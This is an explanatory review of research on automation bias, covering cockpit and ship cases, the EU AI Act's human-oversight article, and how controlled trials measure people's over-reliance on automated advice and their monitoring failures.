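# Automation bias and human supervision of automated systems: what controlled trials found and why they disagree

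## What automation bias is, and what a human supervisor is asked to do

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, so that a person misses what the system misses and follows it when it is wrong. The term comes from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s. Researchers have since run experiments with pilots, clinicians, soldiers, officials and members of the public, and their results differ widely. The bias matters in practice because many organisations that automate decisions rely on a human supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes.

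On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty was heading from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its bridge system steered along a programmed route, using a GPS receiver to track the ship's position. According to the shipping news site Marine Link, the wire to the receiver's antenna came loose and the signal stopped. The receiver had a light to warn of a lost signal, but the receiver was in the chart room, which the officers seldom entered at sea. That night the ship ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about ten miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where the officers of the watch thought it was.

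Nobody was killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first in its statement of probable cause, ahead of failings by the company. The officers could also have checked their position with radar, a depth sounder and Loran-C, a radio navigation system that does not use satellites, according to the trade magazine Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*. The magazine's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the crew left the ship's shallow-water alarm at zero instead of three metres on leaving Bermuda, and that at the proper setting it would have sounded over two earlier shoals.

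### The terms

The error on that bridge was an omission error, a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the aid. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from the 2003 Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two of them involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in a mode that left the decision to fire to a soldier, and the soldier confirmed an engagement against a misidentified target.

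Complacency is checking an automated system less often than catching its failures requires. It can go on for years without causing an error. An officer who never compares the GPS position with the depth sounder is complacent even on nights when the GPS works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention at the centre of both. Separate terms are still useful because an experimenter can record either how often people check or what they decide without learning anything about the other.

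Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting an aid's advice when following it would give better results. A sales manager shows it if she drops a forecasting model after one bad month and goes back to less accurate guesses. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar military case, which they call a bias against the automation. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The case fits the definition only loosely because the crew, under extreme stress, seem not to have taken in the correct output, so they could hardly have rejected it.

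Supervisory performance is how well a person detects and corrects the errors of a system they oversee. Much confusion comes from attributing every failure of oversight to the supervisor's thinking. Suppose a system for benefit claims makes twenty wrong decisions in a week and the official who reviews them corrects five. Her supervisory performance is poor, but automation bias may not be the reason. She may have had only one minute per file, or no access to the documents that would have revealed the errors.

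### From Bainbridge to Mosier and Skitka

Concern about how people supervise automated systems is older than the term "automation bias", and at first it was mostly about the job the supervisor was given. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

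Taking over and monitoring are both harder than they look. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at manual control. It also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn this, whereas someone who has to step in during an emergency starts without that knowledge. Monitoring is hard because attention lapses. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write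 down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person can, the person supervising it cannot check each decision as it comes. The supervisor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and so "has been given an impossible task." Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit comes from people watching nearly empty displays, so it does not necessarily apply to a doctor who reviews a recommendation for every patient. But she did explain why adding a human to an automated system might improve safety less than the designer hopes.

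In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka shifted attention from the supervisor's job to the person doing it. They described automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this account, a pilot has working instruments and could read them, but relies instead on the aid's message or the lack of one. Unlike the impossible task Bainbridge described, this supervision can be done, but people leave part of it undone.

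In *Automation*, a report to NASA on the work with Mosier, Skitka tested whether omission errors were more than ordinary lapses of attention. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges strayed into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that all the other instruments were always accurate.

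The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Participants who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Inattention alone cannot explain a gap that large, since everyone had the same gauges to watch. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed the bad advice 3.92 times on average, and all but one followed it at least once.

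### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Following an aid's wrong advice, known as a commission error, is not always a sign of bias. Suppose an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and its user, working alone, would be right in 85. If she can't tell which five cases the aid gets wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then make five commission errors, instead of the fifteen errors she would make on her own. An error counts as bias only if she could have found evidence that the particular advice was wrong, and if finding it was worth the time and effort.

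Skitka's figures show why the distinction matters, since relying on the aid produced better results overall than working alone. Despite their errors, participants with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 in the group without it. Compared with that group, they gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve that it got wrong. Someone who had obeyed the aid throughout would have scored 88.

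Following the aid gave worse results than the students could have achieved with the information available. The gauges and the map were on the same screen and were always right, and the students knew this. Someone who used the aid as a prompt and then checked the instruments could in principle have kept the gain and also got the twelve right, though checking would have taken some attention from the joystick task, which ran without pause. Whether the students showed automation bias therefore depends on the standard of comparison, and a trial that reports only how often people followed bad advice doesn't give the reader enough information to choose one.

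### The supervisor in law

Rules and deployments now rely on someone much like Bainbridge's control-room operator to review a machine's output about job applicants, patients or travellers at a border. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output or halt the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

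When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, the article also bars anyone from acting on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I.

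There is reason to doubt that awareness will do much. Skitka's participants knew that their aid could fail and even underestimated its reliability in announcing events, putting it at about 81 per cent when the true figure was 94, but they still missed events that it failed to announce. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts show it as well as novices. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue from a legal perspective that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. Enforcement is also difficult because, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out, there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised the bias. Awareness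 is one item on a list that also includes the power to override and stop the system, but the value of those powers depends on whether people use them at the right moments, which experiments can test.

### Where the evidence disagrees, and how trials work

The experiments disagree. In some, wrong advice greatly reduces people's accuracy. In others, it has no effect distinguishable from chance, and in still others people reject advice that would have helped them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, that the size and persistence of automation bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability". Interface here means what the person sees and clicks on, and accountability means having to answer for the decision. This cautious judgement is probably right, but they give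 no numbers with it and cite only one systematic review, from 2017.

Accident reports cannot fill the gap, because investigators study the ships that ran aground and not the many voyages on which an officer noticed a bad position and corrected it. Comparisons between organisations have a different problem, which is that the organisations differ in several ways at once. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has very similar functions, and attribute their opposite failures to the Army's preference for automatic operation and the Navy's for human decisions. They may well be right, but the two services also differed in their crews, their enemies and the decade in which the accidents happened.

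A randomised trial lets chance decide who gets the aid. If a hundred doctors each toss a coin and those who get heads work with the software, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, age, patience and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any difference in their results beyond what luck could produce is then due to the software. But doctors vary a great deal, so luck can produce quite large differences between small groups.

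In a within-person comparison, each participant works both with and without the aid and serves as their own control. This removes differences in skill between people from the comparison, so a much smaller trial can detect the same effect. However, the first session can affect performance in the second. If a radiologist reads fifty scans without the software on Monday and the same fifty with it on Tuesday, she will remember some of them, and part of her improvement will come from memory.

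Researchers therefore leave a washout period, a gap between the two sessions long enough for radiologists to forget the scans. A few weeks may be enough for that, but may not be enough for them to forget what they learned about the software. A radiologist who saw it miss an obvious tumour in the first session may well still distrust it in the second. Starting half the participants with the aid and half without it spreads such effects over both conditions but does not remove them.

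## How a trial turns over-reliance into a number

Researchers can assign the aid at random, but they still have to decide what to count as over-reliance. Two teams could watch the same people do the same task and report effects of 5 and 50 per cent without either making a mistake, because they made different choices. Some of these choices are made before anyone has answered a case, and others at the end, when the teams pick a formula.

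### Building the trial

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested how physicians handle diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. A trial like this needs cases with known answers, and this one used eight X-rays that a panel of radiologists chose from a public database to cover different illnesses and levels of difficulty.

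Researchers must next decide which cases get wrong advice. Human experts prepared accurate and inaccurate advice, and each physician got accurate advice on six X-rays and inaccurate advice on two, chosen at random. The same X-ray therefore came with wrong advice for some physicians and right advice for others, so the difficulty of the X-rays cannot explain why physicians did worse on the wrong-advice cases.

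A trial that uses a working AI system loses this protection, because the system often fails on cases that people also find hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. In one calculation, they took the cases on which an unaided person and the AI disagreed, and used a second unaided person's answer to decide between them. The second person was right 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but only 47 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. Nobody had seen any advice, but in a trial without an unaided group, a reader could easily mistake a 24-point gap like this for an effect of the AI's advice.

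Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working system in *Stuck on Suggestions* so that people would face realistic errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the system's predictions.

The researcher must also choose when the advice appears. In a decide-first trial, people commit to an answer, see the advice and may then revise. In an advice-first trial, they see the advice from the start, as Gaube's physicians did. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 used a decide-first procedure and four an advice-first one, so at least two used both. A decide-first trial lets the researcher compare answers from before and after the advice in every case, but deciding first may also change how people treat the advice.

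Lastly, the researchers have to sort the answers into right and wrong. This is easy with a yes-or-no question, but Rosbach's experts gave percentages. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires that share of tumour cells. If the true figure is 30, moving from 26 to 24 after seeing the prediction counts as an error, but moving from 30 to 90 does not.

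### One set of answers, six results

In a hypothetical trial of 100 yes-or-no cases, an aid is right on 80 and wrong on 20. People working alone are right on 75 per cent of each group, or 60 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. With the aid, they are right on 90 per cent of the first group (72 cases) and 50 per cent of the second (10 cases).

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | aided accuracy on right-advice cases − aided accuracy on wrong-advice cases | 90 − 50 = 40 points |
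| Loss against the unaided baseline | unaided accuracy on wrong-advice cases − aided accuracy on the same cases | 75 − 50 = 25 points |
| Harmful switches, out of all cases | changes from right to wrong after wrong advice ÷ all cases | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| Harmful switches, out of the opportunities for one | the same changes ÷ wrong-advice cases first answered correctly | 5 ÷ 15 = 33% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong-advice cases | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
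| Net change | aided accuracy − unaided accuracy, over all cases | 82 − 75 = +7 points |

The two rows on harmful switches are based on the assumptions that the unaided answers are people's first answers and that every change on a wrong-advice case is harmful. The number of correct answers then falls from fifteen to ten, which makes five harmful switches.

The accuracy gap is the easiest of these figures to obtain, since it requires no unaided group, and the easiest to misread. Only 25 of the 40 points are harm from wrong advice, which lowered accuracy from 75 to 50 per cent. The other 15 are the benefit of right advice, which raised it from 75 to 90 per cent. The gap would still be 40 points if people working alone had been right on 50 per cent of all the cases, though wrong advice would then have done no harm. It would also be 40 points if they had been right on 90 per cent, and all of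 it would then be harm.

Agreement with wrong advice has a similar weakness. In the example, people agree with the aid on ten wrong-advice cases, but they would have got five of those wrong on their own. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers cannot separate reliance from what would have happened anyway unless they measure performance both with and without the advice.

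A hospital manager would want to know the net change, but it depends heavily on how many errors the experimenter put in. People in the example gain 15 points on average when the advice is right and lose 25 when it is wrong. If they behaved the same way with an aid that was right in 95 per cent of cases, they would gain 13 points over all cases. At 62.5 per cent reliability, gains and losses would cancel out, and below that the aid would make them worse. A useful aid can therefore look harmful in a trial that includes enough errors.

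Real data show the same two opposite effects, though smaller. Differences between Berger and colleagues' estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, its advice raised overall accuracy by roughly 3 points.

### Switches, and what to divide them by

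Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. They counted harmful switches, in which an expert's correct first estimate became incorrect after an incorrect prediction, and divided them by all the aided estimates. That denominator includes images on which the system was right and images that the expert had already got wrong, where a harmful switch was impossible. Suppose the system was wrong on a quarter of the images and the experts had first been right on three-quarters of those. Then harmful switches would make up 7 per cent of all estimates but 37 per cent of the estimates where one was possible. Both figures are legitimate, but someone who compares 7 per cent from one trial with 37 per cent from another may mistake a difference in denominators for a disagreement.

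The two-week gap causes another problem, because an expert who looks at the same tissue again may well give a different estimate even without advice. Near the 25 per cent threshold, a small change can cross the line and count as a switch, so some of the 7 per cent may be ordinary inconsistency. A group that made both sets of estimates unaided would show how much of it is.

Counting harmful switches also detects only over-reliance, since someone who ignores every recommendation never makes one. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023, and He, Kuiper and Gadiraju express both as fractions in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

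In the invented trial, people start with 20 wrong answers on the right-advice cases and end with eight. If nobody changed a correct answer to a wrong one in those cases, they corrected 12 of 20, so their relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. When the advice was wrong, they kept 10 of their 15 correct answers, so their relative self-reliance is 67 per cent, and the other 33 per cent are the harmful switches. The two measures need to be read together, because a person who always follows the aid would score 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and one who always ignores it would score the reverse.

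Both measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance from such a case, because the person might have kept the same answer without the advice. The exclusion is sensible, but it removes 65 of the 100 cases in the example, including the five in which the person and the aid agreed on a wrong answer. An older method also counts those five as over-reliance, because the final answer matched wrong advice, so it would report ten instances where Schemmer's method reports five.

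Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that took the older approach, ten that took Schemmer's and two that took a third, which measures whether the AI's influence helped or hurt. Eight studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. In the example, people agree with the aid on 82 per cent of cases and switch to its answer in 17 (49 per cent) of the 35 cases where they first disagreed. Neither rate shows whether the advice was correct. The reviewers concluded that the field has not agreed on a set of measures.

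When answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer). A pathologist who first estimates 40 per cent, sees a prediction of 20 and settles on 30 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The formula can't be used when the first answer equals the advice, because it would divide by zero. It gives values below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. Researchers commonly trim these values, which can hide how strongly people reacted. The weight also doesn't show whether the advice was right or badly wrong.

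### Telling good advice from bad

Two people can make the same number of harmful switches for different reasons. One may be unable to tell good advice from bad, while the other has some ability to tell them apart but accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, gives each of these a number. Berger and colleagues apply it to the cases on which a person's first answer and the advice disagree. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. Then:

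Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z of 50 per cent is 0 and z of 84 per cent is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. A positive criterion means they tend to reject advice, and a negative criterion means they tend to accept it.

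In the invented trial, H is 60 per cent and F is 33 per cent, which gives a sensitivity of 0.68 and a criterion of 0.09. These people have a modest ability to tell good advice from bad, and hardly any general leaning towards accepting or rejecting it. In the ten datasets, people accepted right advice in 34 per cent of disagreements and wrong advice in 20 per cent. Those pooled rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63, although the values varied a lot between datasets. These people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to change their minds. Across these tasks, people failed more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

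Separating the two numbers also helps show whether a better overall score means that people got better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an aid is mostly right, the score can rise just because people follow it more often.

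The same theory can also be applied in a way that changes what its symbols mean. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a person tries to detect the event itself, such as a tumour on a scan. Sensitivity is then the ability to tell tumours from healthy tissue, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before answering yes. Leaning towards an aid's answer is part of using it well. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best user of an alarm has two criteria, a looser one when the alarm sounds and a stricter one when it stays silent.

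We can work out how much people should rely on the aid in the invented trial if yes and no are equally common, both kinds of error are equally bad, and people's mistakes are independent of the aid's. Since the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, its answer is four times as likely to be correct as the opposite one. The best policy is therefore to overrule it only when one's own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than four to one. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time alone has a sensitivity of 1.35 in this second sense. The standard model predicts that, under this policy, she will be right in 96 per cent of cases where the advice is right, 36 per cent of cases where it is wrong, and 84 per cent of cases overall.

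This ideal user has an accuracy gap of about 59 points and a loss of 39 points against the unaided baseline. Both are much worse than the 40 and 25 points in the example, yet she gets more cases right. By this standard, the people in the example relied on the aid too little, even though wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 25 points.

Whether following an aid's advice counts as over-reliance depends on whether people could have checked it, as Skitka's students could with their gauges, so a trial needs to account for what its participants could have known. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to do this. It separates what people lose by following the aid too often or too seldom from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

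### What to compare the answers with

An unaided group is the only usual comparison that shows whether people would have been better off without the aid and doesn't require anyone to commit to an answer first. If both groups answer the same cases, it measures both the gain when the advice is right and the loss when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues chose not to have one, partly because checking somebody else's answer is a different task from producing one's own. An unaided group also cannot show why wrong advice did damage, since a colleague's wrong advice might have done as much.

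Comparing wrong advice with correct advice keeps the task the same for everyone. In Gaube's study, radiologists did about 40 per cent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38 per cent better. Because bad advice was assigned to X-rays at random, the quality of the advice must have caused the difference. But the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from bad advice doing harm rather than good advice helping. The researchers call physicians "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, which was true of 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the others. Since each physician saw only two such cases, and some of the X-rays involved well-known blind spots, some of these physicians might have misdiagnosed both cases without any advice.

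If people answer before they see the advice, researchers can compare each person's first and final answers and tell a harmful switch from an error that was there from the start. This is the most informative comparison for a single decision, but many real systems show their output immediately. For example, a radiologist whose software marks a suspicious area as the scan opens never forms the unaided first answer that such a trial records.

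In the remaining design, everyone gets the same advice, but some people believe it comes from a machine and others believe it comes from a person. Any difference between the two groups is due to that belief. Because both groups receive the advice, the design cannot show whether it did harm unless the trial also includes an unaided group or records people's answers before they see the advice.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

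Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) argue that the harm from wrong AI advice resembles the known harm of wrong information from any source. A physician who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also stop considering alternatives too soon. If that fully explains the harm, trials of wrong AI advice have measured a general weakness in human judgement, and researchers have misattributed it to automation. The trial that prompted the objection, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* by Qazi and colleagues, could not test this explanation because it compared flawed AI advice with error-free AI advice.

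A proper test would give two groups identical wrong advice, labelled as human for one and as machine for the other, while a third group worked without advice. If the wrong advice lowered accuracy from 75 to 50 per cent under both labels, the objection would be right for that task. If accuracy fell to 50 per cent under the machine label but only to 65 under the human one, 15 of the 25 percentage points lost under the machine label would be due to people's belief that a machine was advising them.

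Gaube and colleagues ran most of this test, but without the unaided group. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist, although human experts had written all of it. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but neither their diagnoses nor those of the other physicians differed reliably between the labels. Diagnoses were worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. These results fit the objection well, but they do not prove that the label has no effect. The estimates leaned towards better diagnoses under the human label, and for radiologists the margin of error runs from slightly lower odds of a correct diagnosis under that label to more than double the odds.

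A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), varied the label again but gave only correct advice. This time physicians rated advice labeled as AI more highly than advice labeled as human, and they were most accurate when AI-labeled advice came with marks on the X-ray. Because the trial included no wrong advice, it provides no direct evidence about harm. It does suggest that physicians' opinions of AI advice are too unstable to predict much.

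Outside medicine, labelling advice as human or AI can change people's behaviour. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, recruited over 1,100 online workers for experiments on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm and guessing whether someone earned at least $50,000. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice with an icon of a person or a computer, and answered again. The researchers based the advice on the average answers of about 50 people and told all participants that its source was 80 per cent accurate.

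People changed their answers more often for advice labelled as AI on paintings, cities and incomes, and more often for advice labelled as human on sarcasm. This matched their beliefs, as between 62 and 67 per cent thought the AI was better at the first three tasks and 80 per cent thought humans were better at sarcasm. Accuracy on the paintings rose by 11.8 points with advice labelled as AI and by 7.1 points with the same advice labelled as human. On sarcasm it rose by 3.3 points under either label. Once people had decided to use the advice, they moved their answers by similar amounts whichever label it carried. These accuracy figures combine right and wrong advice, so they do not show whether people were worse at resisting an AI's mistakes. But someone who uses a source's advice more often will probably also follow more of its errors.

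Researchers have also used the human-or-AI label in an aircraft-identification task. Another variation hides the source. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), an experiment on honesty in a die-rolling task, some participants learned only that their advice was equally likely to come from a person or an algorithm. Researchers can compare each label with this neutral group to see whether one label attracts people or the other puts them off.

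The objection is probably right that much of the harm would occur with any trusted adviser. There is weaker evidence that labelling advice as a machine's has a separate effect, and the direction of that effect seems to depend on what people believe machines are good at. But Gaube's and Vodrahalli's experiments used advice from people, so participants never saw the kinds of mistakes an AI system makes. Those mistakes could be easier to catch than a colleague's because they look absurd, or harder because people don't expect them.

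A supervisor's error does the same damage to an organisation whether or not a colleague's advice would also have caused it. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If people are just as likely to follow wrong advice from a colleague, the awareness of automation bias that the AI Act calls for in overseers addresses only part of the cause. Having people form a judgement before they see any advice may help more.

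## Watching a machine that rarely fails: the monitoring experiments

Unlike a doctor who receives a wrong recommendation, people who monitor an automated system often have nothing to disagree with, because the system handles events by itself and may give no sign when it fails. They have to notice the problem unprompted, usually while doing other work. They therefore typically make omission errors, as the officers on the Royal Majesty did when they kept trusting a GPS position after the signal had stopped.

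To reproduce this situation, researchers give people a manual task that needs steady attention and have a program monitor certain events for them. The researchers make the program miss some of those events. The main result is the detection rate, the share of these misses that the person catches.

### Steady machines and erratic ones

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, who flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed at about 88 per cent for some people and about 56 per cent for others, and for the rest it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

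After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught roughly a third of its failures, whereas people with the changing routine caught about four in five. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed. They could clearly see the failures, so they missed them because they had other things to do.

Whether people had other tasks may also explain an earlier negative result. In the late 1980s, researchers tested people on a simulated air-traffic-control task in which a computer pointed out possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally missed one. The researchers expected the computer's help to make people less alert, but people with this help detected the missed conflicts about as well as people without it. Monitoring seems to have been the participants' main job, much as it was for the people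 in the 1993 experiments who did nothing else.

The groups in the 1993 experiment differed in whether the automated routine's performance stayed constant or changed. One of the constant routines missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so the result doesn't quite prove that people stop watching a machine because it is good. The comparison also cannot show how much worse people did than they would have done with no automation, because both groups had it.

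### The same events with and without an aid

The experiment with 80 students from the discussion of omission errors above, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in a journal in 1999, did include people without automation. Students with the aid detected 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 per cent for students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In one passage of her NASA report, Skitka gives 65 per cent instead of 59, which contradicts her own average. This may be a slip, since the students followed the aid's wrong recommendations 65 per cent of the time.

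The 38-percentage-point gap is large even for an experiment of this size. The spread of scores in Skitka's report implies a true gap of between 26 and 49 points for students doing this task.

Students without the aid responded correctly to only 82 per cent of the other 88 events, although these were of the same kinds. The 97 per cent figure is probably higher because of the scoring. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, the experimenters counted any response as a success, even the wrong button, because it showed that the student had noticed something. They applied the same rule to both groups, so the comparison between them is still valid, but the detection rates measure whether students noticed an event, not whether they responded correctly.

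Skitka ran a second experiment on the same simulator to test whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems. On average, the aid's failures led to 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six, or 31 per cent. Skitka found no evidence that pairs made fewer of these errors than students working alone. With 48 crews of each kind, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

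The experiment also varied what students were told. Some were told only that they could check the aid's recommendations, others that they must, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check. Their omission errors did not fall detectably. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no difference to either kind of error.

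This is a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, but it gives little reason to think training would help people monitor. A student who remembers the warning can check a wrong recommendation when it appears, but nothing reminds the student to look when the aid fails to announce an event.

### From a good record to a missed failure

Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, starts with competing tasks. Students in Skitka's experiment had to follow a moving target with a joystick throughout each trial, and they had to look away from it to check the gauges. If an aid also monitors the gauges, they have a good reason to leave that task to the aid.

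Skitka's aid announced 94 of every 100 events, so a student who checked the gauges, either after an announcement or while the aid was silent, would nearly always find that the aid was right. Checking takes attention and rarely reveals an error, so over time she checks less often.

How many failures she misses as a result depends on how long each one stays visible. In this experiment, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button. A student who glanced at it at least every ten seconds would see every event, while one who glanced every 30 seconds would catch about one in three of those the aid failed to announce. On a ship, a wrong position can stay on the display for hours, so an officer can catch it with far fewer checks.

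Lack of feedback keeps the habit going. Once the gauge had returned to normal, the student had no sign that she had missed anything, so the aid seemed to have worked perfectly. Suppose she independently checked one event in four. With an aid that misses six events in 100, she would find a failure only about once in every 67 events. She would miss most of the failures that might have changed her mind, and between the ones she found, she would see a long run of evidence that checking was unnecessary.

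This would explain why changing reliability helped in 1993. People whose routine became much less reliable in every second ten-minute period kept meeting failures, so they had a reason to keep looking. Consistent with this, later experiments on how automation bias develops found that experiencing a failure affected people more than a period in which the aid worked reliably. A supervisor who has seen the system fail may well watch it differently from one who, like Skitka's students, has only heard that it can.

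Some of Skitka's results fit the account less well. If the aid freed attention for other work, students who had it should have been better at following the target with the joystick. They were not measurably better, and they found the experiment just as difficult as students without the aid did. Either the aid freed too little attention to make a measurable difference to the joystick scores, or the students did not use the spare attention for tracking.

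Skitka's preferred explanations were partly social. She told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and compared the effect with the way individuals make less effort in a group, with the computer as a member of the team. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility did make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But there were only 39 students, and Skitka asked them about this after the flights, so some may have noticed how much they had relied on the aid and answered accordingly. The social explanation is also compatible with the attentional one, since a person who feels less responsible for the gauges has less reason to look at them.

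### Long watches and rare events

Attention can also decline when a person has nothing else to do. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and the classic demonstration is Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and reported the rare double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

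This appears to conflict with the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had no other task, probably because they had to detect different things. A double step is brief and looks much like an ordinary one, so people can miss it in a momentary lapse of attention, but they can still notice a malfunction after such a lapse if it stays on a display for several seconds.

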